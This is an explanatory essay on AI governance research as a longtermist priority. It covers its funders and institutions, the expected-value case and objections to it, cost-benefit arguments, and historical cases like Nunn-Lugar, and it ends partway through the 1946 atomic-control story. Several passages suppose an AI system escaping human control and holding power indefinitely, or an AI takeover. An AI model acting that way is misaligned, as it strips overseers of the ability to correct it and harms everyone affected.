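# Research on governing advanced AI as a longtermist priority: aims, agendas and funding

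## What AI governance research is and who does and funds it

AI governance is the set of norms, laws, policies and institutions, public and private, that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers who study it ask, for example, what a government should require of a company before it releases a powerful model, how rival states could check that each is keeping an agreement about AI, or who inside a company should have the power to stop a release. Since the mid-2010s, a small group of donors has paid for much of this work. They fund it largely because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

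Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, found that AI governance researchers have many different motives and expectations, but that many share the belief that shaping AI's effects on society is a top global priority.

### Terms

Writers on AI governance use too many terms for the technology they want to govern. Maas counted 69, with 101 definitions. "Advanced AI" is among the loosest. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), an early and influential research agenda, used it for systems substantially more capable and more dangerous than those of 2018, without defining it more precisely. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Maas points out that people may only be able to tell that a system was transformative after it has spread through the economy, which makes the term awkward to put in a law.

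A poor definition can badly weaken a law. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Because computers kept getting faster, officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Catastrophic risk is the broader risk of harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Dafoe gives four ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Rulers could use lie detection, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors to build a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. A great power could start a preventive war because AI threatens to shift the balance of power against it, or a crisis could escalate faster than humans can manage. Developers could build systems that outperform humans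 across the board and do not share human values. Competition could also lead companies and states to give up their values little by little to keep pace with one another. Not all of these catastrophes would be existential. A war could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave survivors who rebuild, while a permanent dictatorship could count as existential without killing many.

Dafoe did not say that such outcomes were likely. He focused on them partly because markets are less likely to deal with them, and partly because he was writing for people who already cared most about extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways of doing good. He also described all four as externalities, meaning that they harm people other than those who cause them, including people in other countries and later generations. A company that pays to prevent such harm bears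 the cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, which is the usual argument for spending public or charitable money on the problem.

### From a donor to a change in risk

Several things must happen before charitable money lowers any risk. A donor gives to, or takes advice from, a grantmaker, an organisation or person that decides or recommends where the money goes. The grantmaker pays a research organisation, which produces research or trains people to do this kind of work. The research or the trained person reaches a decision-maker, such as an official, a legislator or a manager at an AI company. The decision-maker then decides differently, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

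In an invented example, a retired software founder gives $2 million to a fund. The fund's staff grant $300,000 of it to an institute in London, which pays two researchers for a year to work out what AI companies should have to tell the government when a model turns out to be good at designing pathogens. They write a report that includes a draft reporting form. A civil servant who is short of time copies the form into a regulation. Eighteen months later a company fills it in, an official reads it, and the company delays a release until it has fixed its safeguards. This lowers the chance that someone uses the model to start an epidemic by a small amount that nobody can measure.

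Any of these steps could have gone differently. The institute might have written the report without the grant, the civil servant might already have had a good form, and the company might have delayed the release anyway. The regulation might also push developers towards a country with laxer rules, which would raise the risk. Outsiders can read the report and often find out the size of the grant. It is much harder for them to learn why the civil servant chose one form over another, and the change in risk is always an estimate.

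Most of the money and work in the field follows roughly this path, and the field's history is largely about people setting up each step. The path is sometimes shorter, because some donors choose grantees themselves and some researchers work inside the company or ministry they hope to influence.

### A short history

That history begins with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study big-picture questions about human civilisation. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a final report by one of its long-serving researchers, Sandberg (2024) recalls early years with three salaried researchers besides the director, who sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. AI was one interest among several until 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*,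 which became a bestseller in 2014. A 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman was already governance research, though it wasn't called that. It modelled a race between AI projects that must trade safety against speed, and found that a winner-takes-all prize can push them to hurry.

Funding grew in 2015, when Elon Musk donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, then a volunteer-run non-profit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The donation followed a conference the institute held in Puerto Rico that January. The institute invited proposals for about $6 million of the money, and nearly 300 applicants responded. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, reviewed the proposals, judged that there were more good ones than the budget would cover, and added $1,186,000. The competition funded 37 projects on AI safety in the widest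 sense, so none of these totals is for governance alone. The projects included work on how machines could learn human preferences, a study of AI's economic effects, a project on human control of weapons and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy.

Open Philanthropy thought that the extra projects would very probably have received nothing from this competition without its grant, but that some would have found money elsewhere. The most significant risk it saw was that the research would not be useful.

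The grantmaker also did not know which policies to support. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an account of its strategy, Berger and Oehlsen explain that it therefore funded academic research, new institutions and ways of bringing people into the field, and that many of its grantees disagreed with one another. In 2016 it estimated a 10% or greater chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, which felt very bold at the time. When Berger and Oehlsen wrote, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of June 2033 for artificial general intelligence, a related but different milestone.

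The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) dates from the same years, though when it started depends on what one counts. A research group on the global politics of AI formed at Yale in 2016. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, joined FHI and set up a Governance of AI Program there. GovAI's website gives 2018 as its founding year, while its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts ten years from the Yale group. According to Sandberg, the Oxford team existed because even if engineers learned how to make AI safe, getting people to build and deploy it that way would be a separate problem. The team became FHI's largest and left the university in 2021.

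The audience for this research changed within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, dates the growth of interest in regulating AI to that winter and the following year. Specialist terms began to appear in official use, such as "frontier AI" at the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and "general-purpose AI" in the European Union's AI Act. Berger and Oehlsen add that as AI became worth more money, a well-financed opposition to many AI safety efforts appeared.

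The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) shut on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement says that its host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames slow and rigid administration. He says that getting one small grant into the institute's account took reading and writing 308 emails, even after both the funder and the university had approved it. He admits some bias, and the closing statement also comes from the institute's side. A large part of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant of 2018 went unspent because the faculty lacked the administrative capacity to hire people and then stopped hiring.

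### Who does the research and who pays

University centres remain, among them Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012 with an FHI administrator as its founding executive director. GovAI is now an institute independent of any university and chooses its own staff and projects. Think tanks work closer to government and usually cover many subjects besides AI. RAND is the best known, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington is younger and more specialised. Legal research institutes include the Institute for Law & AI, which published Maas's work. Training programmes prepare people to work in the field, often within organisations that also publish research. GovAI runs three-month fellowships alongside its research, and FHI had a two-year scheme for young researchers from 2018.

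The donors who fund AI governance research often don't choose the grants themselves. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, give through Good Ventures, a foundation with no staff. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna explains that they work with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded, to research causes and recommend grants. She says that for years she was glad someone was working on AI safety but did not fully feel the urgency, and that she relied on the judgement of colleagues closer to the subject. So at least in the early years, the grantmakers behind some of the field's most important grants were more convinced of the need for them than one of the two donors was.

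Coefficient Giving and the smaller Longview Philanthropy both advise donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient gave more than six times as much as Longview to AI safety in 2025, counting technical and policy work together. The bulletin's figures are often best guesses.

A pooled fund combines money from several donors and lets one team spend it. Coefficient Giving acted as outsourced staff for Good Ventures for most of its history, but it has also moved towards pooled funding. It announced in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that its programmes would become funds that other donors can join.

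AI companies also provide funding. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with philanthropic partners, supported the AI Safety Fund, a pool of just over $10 million created in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The OpenAI Foundation, which has ties to a single company, is a newer funder and could give much more.

### Where governance research shades into other work

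Dafoe distinguishes technical safety research, which studies how to build AI, from governance research, which studies the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. The distinction works in easy cases. An engineer who trains a model to refuse requests for weapon designs is doing technical work, while someone who asks whether the law should require companies to do this, and who would check that they comply, is doing governance research.

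Testing what an AI model can do involves both technical and governance research, and a funder could reasonably file it under either. Running the test takes technical skill, but the result is of little use to a government until someone has worked out what it implies. Luca Righetti tried to do this for biological weapons at GovAI in 2025, using a simple risk model that combined historical cases, expert judgement and forecasts. Righetti estimated that if AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The expert reviewers and forecasters who checked the work arrived at similar medians, with high uncertainty.

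The border with advocacy is harder to draw, and more people have a stake in where it lies. In principle, researchers look for an answer, while advocates try to persuade others to adopt one they already hold. The jobs also suit different temperaments. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* advises against the work for people who would be frustrated by tailoring their message to audiences who do not share all their views. But much governance research ends in a recommendation, which somebody has to take to the people who could act on it. In a second review, *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), Maas sorts the literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that prescribes, and calls the last group "research or advocacy" without separating the two. Once FHI's researchers had an important insight to spread, they favoured what Sandberg calls a form of advocacy, and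 GovAI's staff write opinion pieces for newspapers.

Researchers employed by AI companies may have real influence over how their employer handles risk, as 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* notes, but working there may also help the company build more capable systems sooner.

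## The argument from the long-run future and the objections to it

The longtermist case for AI governance has four premises:

1. The future could be vast, with far more people living after the present generation than are alive now.
2. Advanced AI could end that future or make it permanently worse.
3. Governance can change the odds of this happening.
4. Few people work on the problem, so extra effort still goes a long way.

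To conclude that AI governance is among the best uses of charitable money, a donor also has to assume that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs, and that the right way to compare options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The assumption about timing greatly affects the result, because at a discount rate of just 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as the same benefit today. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, but economists are more divided.

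### The premises

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill give several estimates of how many people are still to come. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, there could be 10,000 more centuries with 10 billion lives in each, or 10^14 lives. Their main estimate is at least 10^24, nearly all of which comes from small probabilities that people settle other star systems or that conscious digital beings exist. Following Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), they point out that tiny cuts in the risk of extinction would then be very valuable. Even with 10^14 lives to come, cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives.

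The foreseeable effects of most actions fade over time. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for what they call persistent states, conditions that last extremely long once the world is in them. Extinction is the obvious example. AI could bring about others. A system that escapes human control could keep power indefinitely, or a dictator whom nobody can overthrow could hand power to an AI successor with the same goals. Many people might live under such a regime, so a donor can want to prevent it without accepting the claim, disputed by many philosophers, that it is bad for future people never to exist.

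In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Ord multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, a timeline that now looks slow, by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. They also cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and note that small changes in wording produced implausible changes in the answers to an earlier survey. All these numbers are judgements, since there is no past record from which to calculate them.

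Greaves and MacAskill use a more cautious 0.1%, and guess that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. Spending $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives on their main estimate of the future, or 100 lives on the 10^14 estimate. Malaria nets, their benchmark for near-term good, save 0.025 lives per $100.

Some of this spending would go on technical research, but there are good reasons to think it isn't enough. Suppose a company gains $5 billion by skipping three months of safety tests, and that skipping them adds a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the tests are worth doing. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, a tenth of what it gains by skipping the tests. Better research might make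 the tests quicker, but someone still has to make every developer run them, or companies that do will lose ground to those that don't.

Shulman and Thornley add a problem that arises even among well-meaning developers. If ten of them disagree about how dangerous a model is, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release it, and that estimate is probably too low. Technical success would not stop the dictator either, because he wants an AI that does exactly as it is told. In a 2020 essay, Dafoe also describes structural risks, which are harms that are hard to blame on anyone in particular. For example, the combustion engine led to urban sprawl and climate change, but no single engineer or carmaker was at fault.

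Whether governance can lower a catastrophic risk is a separate question, and at least one case is encouraging. Muehlhauser, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, an account of Open Philanthropy's early grants, recalls that the Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons when it began to break up in 1991. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded a task force on the danger. Ash Carter and colleagues presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then helped draft the law that the senators introduced. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser uses the case only to show that governance can work on this scale. It is a success picked in hindsight, and warheads are much easier to count than dangerous capabilities in software. With AI, it is often unclear whether a given policy would reduce the risk or increase it.

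### Is the problem still neglected?

The fourth premise comes from the three criteria that effective altruists use to choose between problems. Importance, or scale, is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort already goes into it. Neglectedness matters because early funders tend to choose the best projects. An extra $10 million raises spending by 20% in a field with $50 million a year, but by 1% in a field with $1 billion. If equal percentage increases solve equal shares of the problem, the extra money does 20 times as much good in the smaller field.

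In 2020 AI risk was plainly neglected. Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million that year on reducing existential risk from AI, and Greaves and MacAskill found only one major foundation focused on the subject. By 2026 the European Union has an AI law, AI companies pay for some safety research, and several grantmakers compete to find good projects, so AI policy as a whole no longer seems neglected.

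The narrower claim that work on the worst outcomes still gets too few resources holds up better. Countries, like companies, bear only a fraction of the harm from a global catastrophe, so each would rather let others pay to prevent it. Muehlhauser adds that the issues are speculative and lie beyond most organisations' planning horizons. These reasons still apply, though faster AI progress has weakened the point about planning horizons. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial and are unsure whether their conclusion would hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the long-term future. The world spends far less than that, but each new dollar probably buys less than it did in 2020, so estimates from that time need revising downwards.

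### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected-value reasoning and equal concern for future people but denies that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. He argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that, surprisingly, a high level of risk weakens the longtermist case.

Suppose every century carries the same extinction risk r, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

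v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At r = 20% this is only 4v.

Now suppose a donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. So the gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out. With r = 20% and f = 10%, the chance of survival rises by 2 percentage points and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v, or a tenth of a century's value. With r = 2%, the chance rises by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When risk is high, there is more to remove, but the people saved probably have a shorter future. Even removing this century's risk entirely can't be worth more than v.

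More generous assumptions help the argument less than one might expect. The same 10% cut at 20% risk is worth 0.5v if a century's value grows in proportion to how far in the future it is, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of that distance. If v is constant but a donor could somehow cut the risk by 10% in every century, the gain would be about 0.56v.

This seriously undermines Greaves and MacAskill's figures. Even their lowest estimate of 10^14 future lives holds only if the risk stays at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If the risk stays at 20%, survival this century is worth about 5 × 10^10 lives. With that number in their AI calculation, $100 saves the equivalent of 0.05 lives, instead of 100 or a trillion. That is still twice the figure for malaria nets, but if the guess about what $1 billion achieves is even modestly too high, the nets would save more lives per dollar.

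The best reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon fall. Suppose it falls to 0.1% per century after this one. The later centuries are then worth 999v in total, so survival this century is worth 1,000v, and a 2-point increase in the chance of survival gains 20v, 200 times as much as before. The table shows the gain from the same 10% cut under different assumptions about how long the 20% risk lasts and how far it falls.

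| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

The argument requires the current period of high existential risk to end soon and the risk afterwards to be very low. Natural risks are small enough to allow this, since Ord puts the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. The difficulty is human-made risk, because new technology keeps adding to it.

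Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this risk to fall. The first is that humanity may grow wiser, as Carl Sagan and Ord hope, but neither explains how this would reduce risk by a factor of hundreds. The second is a more precise economic argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. But this model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the feared risk comes from technology, and it assumes that society spends its money optimally. The third is that humanity may settle space. This would protect against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence or a group able to release an engineered pandemic could probably reach Mars too.

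Thorstad mentions a fourth reason only in a footnote, but it is the most important one for AI governance. Advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by letting a single authority manage all later risks. If so, the arrival of AI is a one-off danger, and getting through it safely is very valuable. This is somewhat plausible, because a sufficiently capable and well-designed system could watch for engineered pathogens or prevent others from building dangerous AI. However, the dictator scenario also involves a single authority with that much power. The reply works only if AI brings lasting safety without lasting tyranny, and nobody has good evidence on how likely that is.

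But a donor doesn't have to be confident in the time of perils. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that risk will fall to 0.01% after this century, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever, should still value the cut at about 20v. Almost all of that value comes from the 10% chance that risk will fall.

### Tiny probabilities

Many people object to reasoning that lets a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh everything else. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which one option saves a thousand lives for certain and another has a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. They count this worry, known as fanaticism, among the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

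One reply is that theories that avoid fanaticism also have strange consequences. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the last and a far larger prize. Anyone who prefers the safe first gamble to the final one must, at some point in the series, refuse a tiny drop in probability however much the prize grows. That also seems unreasonable, so every option has some implausible consequence.

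Another reply is that the probabilities aren't so small. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, spending $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People take precautions against even smaller risks, such as wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride to guard against a one in a million risk of death. This reply works for governments and very large donors. But someone who gives $10,000 to the same effort has only a one in ten billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and few everyday precautions guard against risks that small.

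The reply also addresses only the probability that the money makes a difference. The estimate of a trillion lives per $100 depends on small probabilities of space settlement or digital minds too. A donor who distrusts those probabilities should use the 10^14 estimate instead, which makes the case much less overwhelming.

### Cluelessness

Even a donor who accepts a high risk of failure needs some idea of the chance of success. The cluelessness objection is that nobody has any idea what their actions will do over thousands of years. In its simplest form, the objection is weak. Going to the shops today changes who meets whom, and so who is born, but there is no reason to expect these effects to be good rather than bad, so they cancel out in expectation.

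The harder cases involve reasons that conflict and don't obviously cancel out. Greaves and MacAskill consider a medieval longtermist who might have tried to help the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, without suspecting how much science would matter. People today may be just as unaware of what matters most.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that a donor can only act on the evidence available, and that it would be too pessimistic to think work on AI safety is as likely to do harm as good. They concede that their probabilities are somewhat arbitrary. If a donor uses a range of probabilities instead of a single number, the range might include some low enough that malaria nets do better. They doubt that any reasonable range would include probabilities that low, though they are less sure of this than they are that a single estimate that low would be unreasonable.

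For governance, the reply seems weaker than for some technical work. A treaty or a licensing law could make a takeover more likely if it drove development into secret programmes, whereas a better method of detecting deception in an AI system seems unlikely to do so. Greaves and MacAskill's most useful suggestion here is that uncertainty is a reason to fund research, provided later governments and donors act on what it finds. That is a stronger argument for funding people to study AI policy than for campaigning for any particular policy.

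### The case from present people's interests

Shulman and Thornley's argument does not appeal to the distant future. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and ask how much the United States government should pay to prevent one under the cost-benefit rules it uses for road safety.

Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war into a 17% risk of catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They list preventive measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and assume the whole package would cut the risk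 by 0.1 percentage points.

That saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. The package passes the cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under the assumptions the two consider more realistic, benefits are over 20 times costs.

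The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs come from much the same people as the longtermist case. The total depends mainly on Ord's risk estimates, and the only defence of the 0.1-percentage-point figure is that the measures would plausibly avert a catastrophe in one of every 1,000 worlds like this one. The calculation is also more complicated when a government faces several catastrophes at once. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction*, give an example in which averting each of five catastrophes is worth its cost on its own, but it may be best to avert only three. This matters most when prevention takes a large share of national income, whereas $40 billion a year is a very small share of America's.

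If the inputs are roughly right, the case justifies government spending on AI safety and governance research, pandemic vaccines and monitoring, and steps to prevent nuclear war. It doesn't justify measures that impose large burdens on people now for a small reduction in extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley's examples include paying researchers not to work on technologies with very small risks, and building large refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation. They would let governments build refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them, and calculate that $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. They think a government that followed this policy would remove almost as much existential risk as one run on longtermist principles, because the cheapest measures provide most of the reduction.

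Shulman and Thornley's case gives governments a strong reason to act, but the choice is much closer for a private donor who cares only about people alive today. Cutting the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, so the $400 billion package costs about $80,000 per life. That is excellent value by the standards of American regulation, but malaria nets save a life for around $4,000. The AI part might do far better than the whole package because it costs so little, but Shulman and Thornley don't separate its effect.

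### Beyond extinction

A cost-benefit analysis that measures harm only in deaths also gives no weight to a future in which everybody survives but society goes badly wrong. Some longtermists now think such futures deserve about as much attention as extinction. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding a catastrophe that destroys nearly all value, from flourishing, which means how good the future is if humanity survives. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) models the value of the future as the product of the two.

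Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future if it survives is on average 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Leaving the chance of survival unchanged but making every future in which humanity survives the best feasible one would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

The ratio depends heavily on the 10% figure. If surviving futures were on average 90% as good as the best, guaranteeing survival would add 18% and perfecting the future only 8%. MacAskill defends the 10% figure by arguing that a near-best future is a narrow target, and that a society could seem wonderful by today's standards and still miss it. The calculation also compares solving each problem completely, when a donor can make only a little progress on either. MacAskill accepts that flourishing is probably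 less tractable than survival and calls this the strongest argument against the view.

Forethought's *Better Futures* series raises questions for AI governance that a focus on extinction would leave out. In it, MacAskill argues that whoever controls the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might gradually become something like a world government. He would therefore prefer several countries to build it together, or one country to do so with power widely shared. He suggests that democratic allies of the United States build more data centres and chip factories to keep some bargaining power. He also wants early work on the legal and political rights of digital beings, and more attention to disasters that kill billions without causing extinction, since these could destroy democracies and leave the survivors less cooperative.

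The most speculative item is the ownership of space. MacAskill thinks the first country or company to seize resources there may keep them indefinitely, and he expects governments to have perhaps a few years between noticing the issue and having to settle it. He sees an opportunity because few experts work on space governance, so persuading a small number of people could be enough.

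## How research is meant to improve decisions about AI

AI governance researchers rarely make the decisions they hope to improve. A chief executive decides whether to release a model, and diplomats decide what to concede in a treaty. Dafoe's 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* uses what he calls a two-stage asset-decision model to explain how research could help such people.

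### Assets and decisions

In the first stage, research creates assets that could later help someone decide well. These include ideas, such as a technical solution or an insight into how rival states will behave, as well as a shared understanding of the risks and a greater willingness to cooperate. They also include competent, well-motivated advisers and the credibility and connections that get them a hearing. In the second stage, perhaps years later, someone faces an important decision and draws on these assets. Dafoe's examples of decision-makers range from AI researchers and activists to generals and heads of state.

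In a hypothetical example, a researcher spends a year studying how inspectors could check that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model. Hardly anyone reads her paper, but she learns a lot about chips and gets to know two officials who work on export controls. Six years later, their government starts talks on limiting AI, and one of the officials asks for her help. She points out that nobody could verify a clause the delegation was about to offer, so the delegation drops it.

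In what Dafoe calls the product model, the value of research lies mainly in written answers to specific questions. By that standard, her grant achieved very little. The model works well for applied research with a clear goal. People who paid for research on Covid-19 vaccines wanted a vaccine, and could tell whether they had got one. Dafoe thinks the model is popular partly because researchers have reasons to encourage it. They have to tell funders concretely what a project will deliver, and their careers depend on publications.

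Dafoe prefers the field-building model, under which most of the value comes from the people who do the research and the network they form. Research projects bring in experts from other disciplines and make them better at the subject. They give standing to people with thoughtful views about long-term risks. They also let senior researchers identify good junior researchers, train them and help them find jobs.

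Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. For technical safety research, he thinks the written product's share is higher but still below half. He may well be right that other assets account for a large share, but his figures are informed guesses with no measurement behind them. Measuring the shares would be very hard, because someone would have to work out how much each paper, adviser and friendship contributed to decisions that mostly still lay in the future. Dafoe had also set up a centre that trained people, and such a centre looks better under the field-building model than if donors judged it only by its papers.

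Dafoe's main argument for it is that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance is almost certain to fail, because too much depends on which governments are strong, what the dangers turn out to be and how people perceive them. But trying to write one teaches the researcher a great deal. Dafoe says he has learned many lessons this way that he would struggle to write down but could apply to a particular situation. Since he thinks advanced AI could take several quite different forms, he also wants the field's expertise to be broad.

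### Soviet weapons in 1991

The Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons, is a useful test of this model because its participants left detailed accounts. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a history written for Open Philanthropy, collects many of them.

In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation began a programme on avoiding nuclear war. Over the following years Carnegie, the MacArthur Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation paid for research and for meetings between American and Soviet experts. Ash Carter of Harvard and William Perry of Stanford often met Senators Nunn and Lugar at Carnegie's events.

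After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Nunn and Les Aspin, a leading member of the House of Representatives, proposed using defence money for humanitarian aid and for securing Soviet weapons. Many in Congress saw this as foreign aid to a rival, the White House gave little support, and the two men withdrew the plan in mid-November. On 19 November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and Perry to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter presented his team's new study of how control over the Soviet arsenal could break down, then stayed to draft a bill with the senators' aides. On 21 November he gave the same briefing to 16 senators. The Senate passed the measure on 25 November by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed it into law on 12 December. It allowed the Pentagon to spend $400 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative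 Threat Reduction*.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists what the programme had achieved by May 2013:

| | Number around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 |

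Muehlhauser describes the warheads as dismantled or eliminated, but the Defense Threat Reduction Agency claims only that destroying the missiles deactivated up to 7,616 warheads, and a warhead without a missile can still be kept in storage. The programme did remove every warhead from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. It also spent almost $200 million on two failed projects in Russia, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors.

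Both of Dafoe's models fit part of this story. Carter's study was a written answer to an urgent question, and Nunn later said it had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. But Carter recalled that his team had finished the study before they had an audience in power, and Hamburg supplied one. One of Carter's Harvard colleagues thought the ideas might never have reached the senators without the relationships people had already built.

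Some of the same people then ran the programme. Perry became Secretary of Defense, and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for it. According to the Department of Defense, Laura Holgate, Carter's assistant at Harvard, later held a senior post on threat reduction too. Carnegie could not have known in 1983 that the Soviet Union would collapse eight years later, so it could hardly have commissioned the right report in advance, but it funded people who were able to write one quickly.

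The foundations' effect is less clear. Congress rejected the Nunn-Aspin plan shortly before Carter's briefing and accepted similar measures shortly afterwards, but other things had also changed. Lugar's support gave the new bill backing from both parties, and Soviet officials had been in Washington asking for help. Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders, rather than American experts, had prompted the law.

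Soskis concludes that Nunn, who was already worried about the weapons, might have got a similar bill through without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union was about to break up. Still, a donor assessing the grants should probably credit them with an earlier start, and perhaps a better-designed law, not with all 7,616 warheads.

### Atomic weapons in 1946

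Experts had many of the same advantages in 1946 and failed anyway. They had also thought about the problem well in advance. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his writing helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the physicist Niels Bohr took the same worry to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, a year before the first atomic test.

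In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on how to control atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, was one of them. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international authority that would own the materials and facilities needed to make atomic weapons and develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes. The consultants described it as "a place to begin" rather than a final plan (Department of State, *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946).

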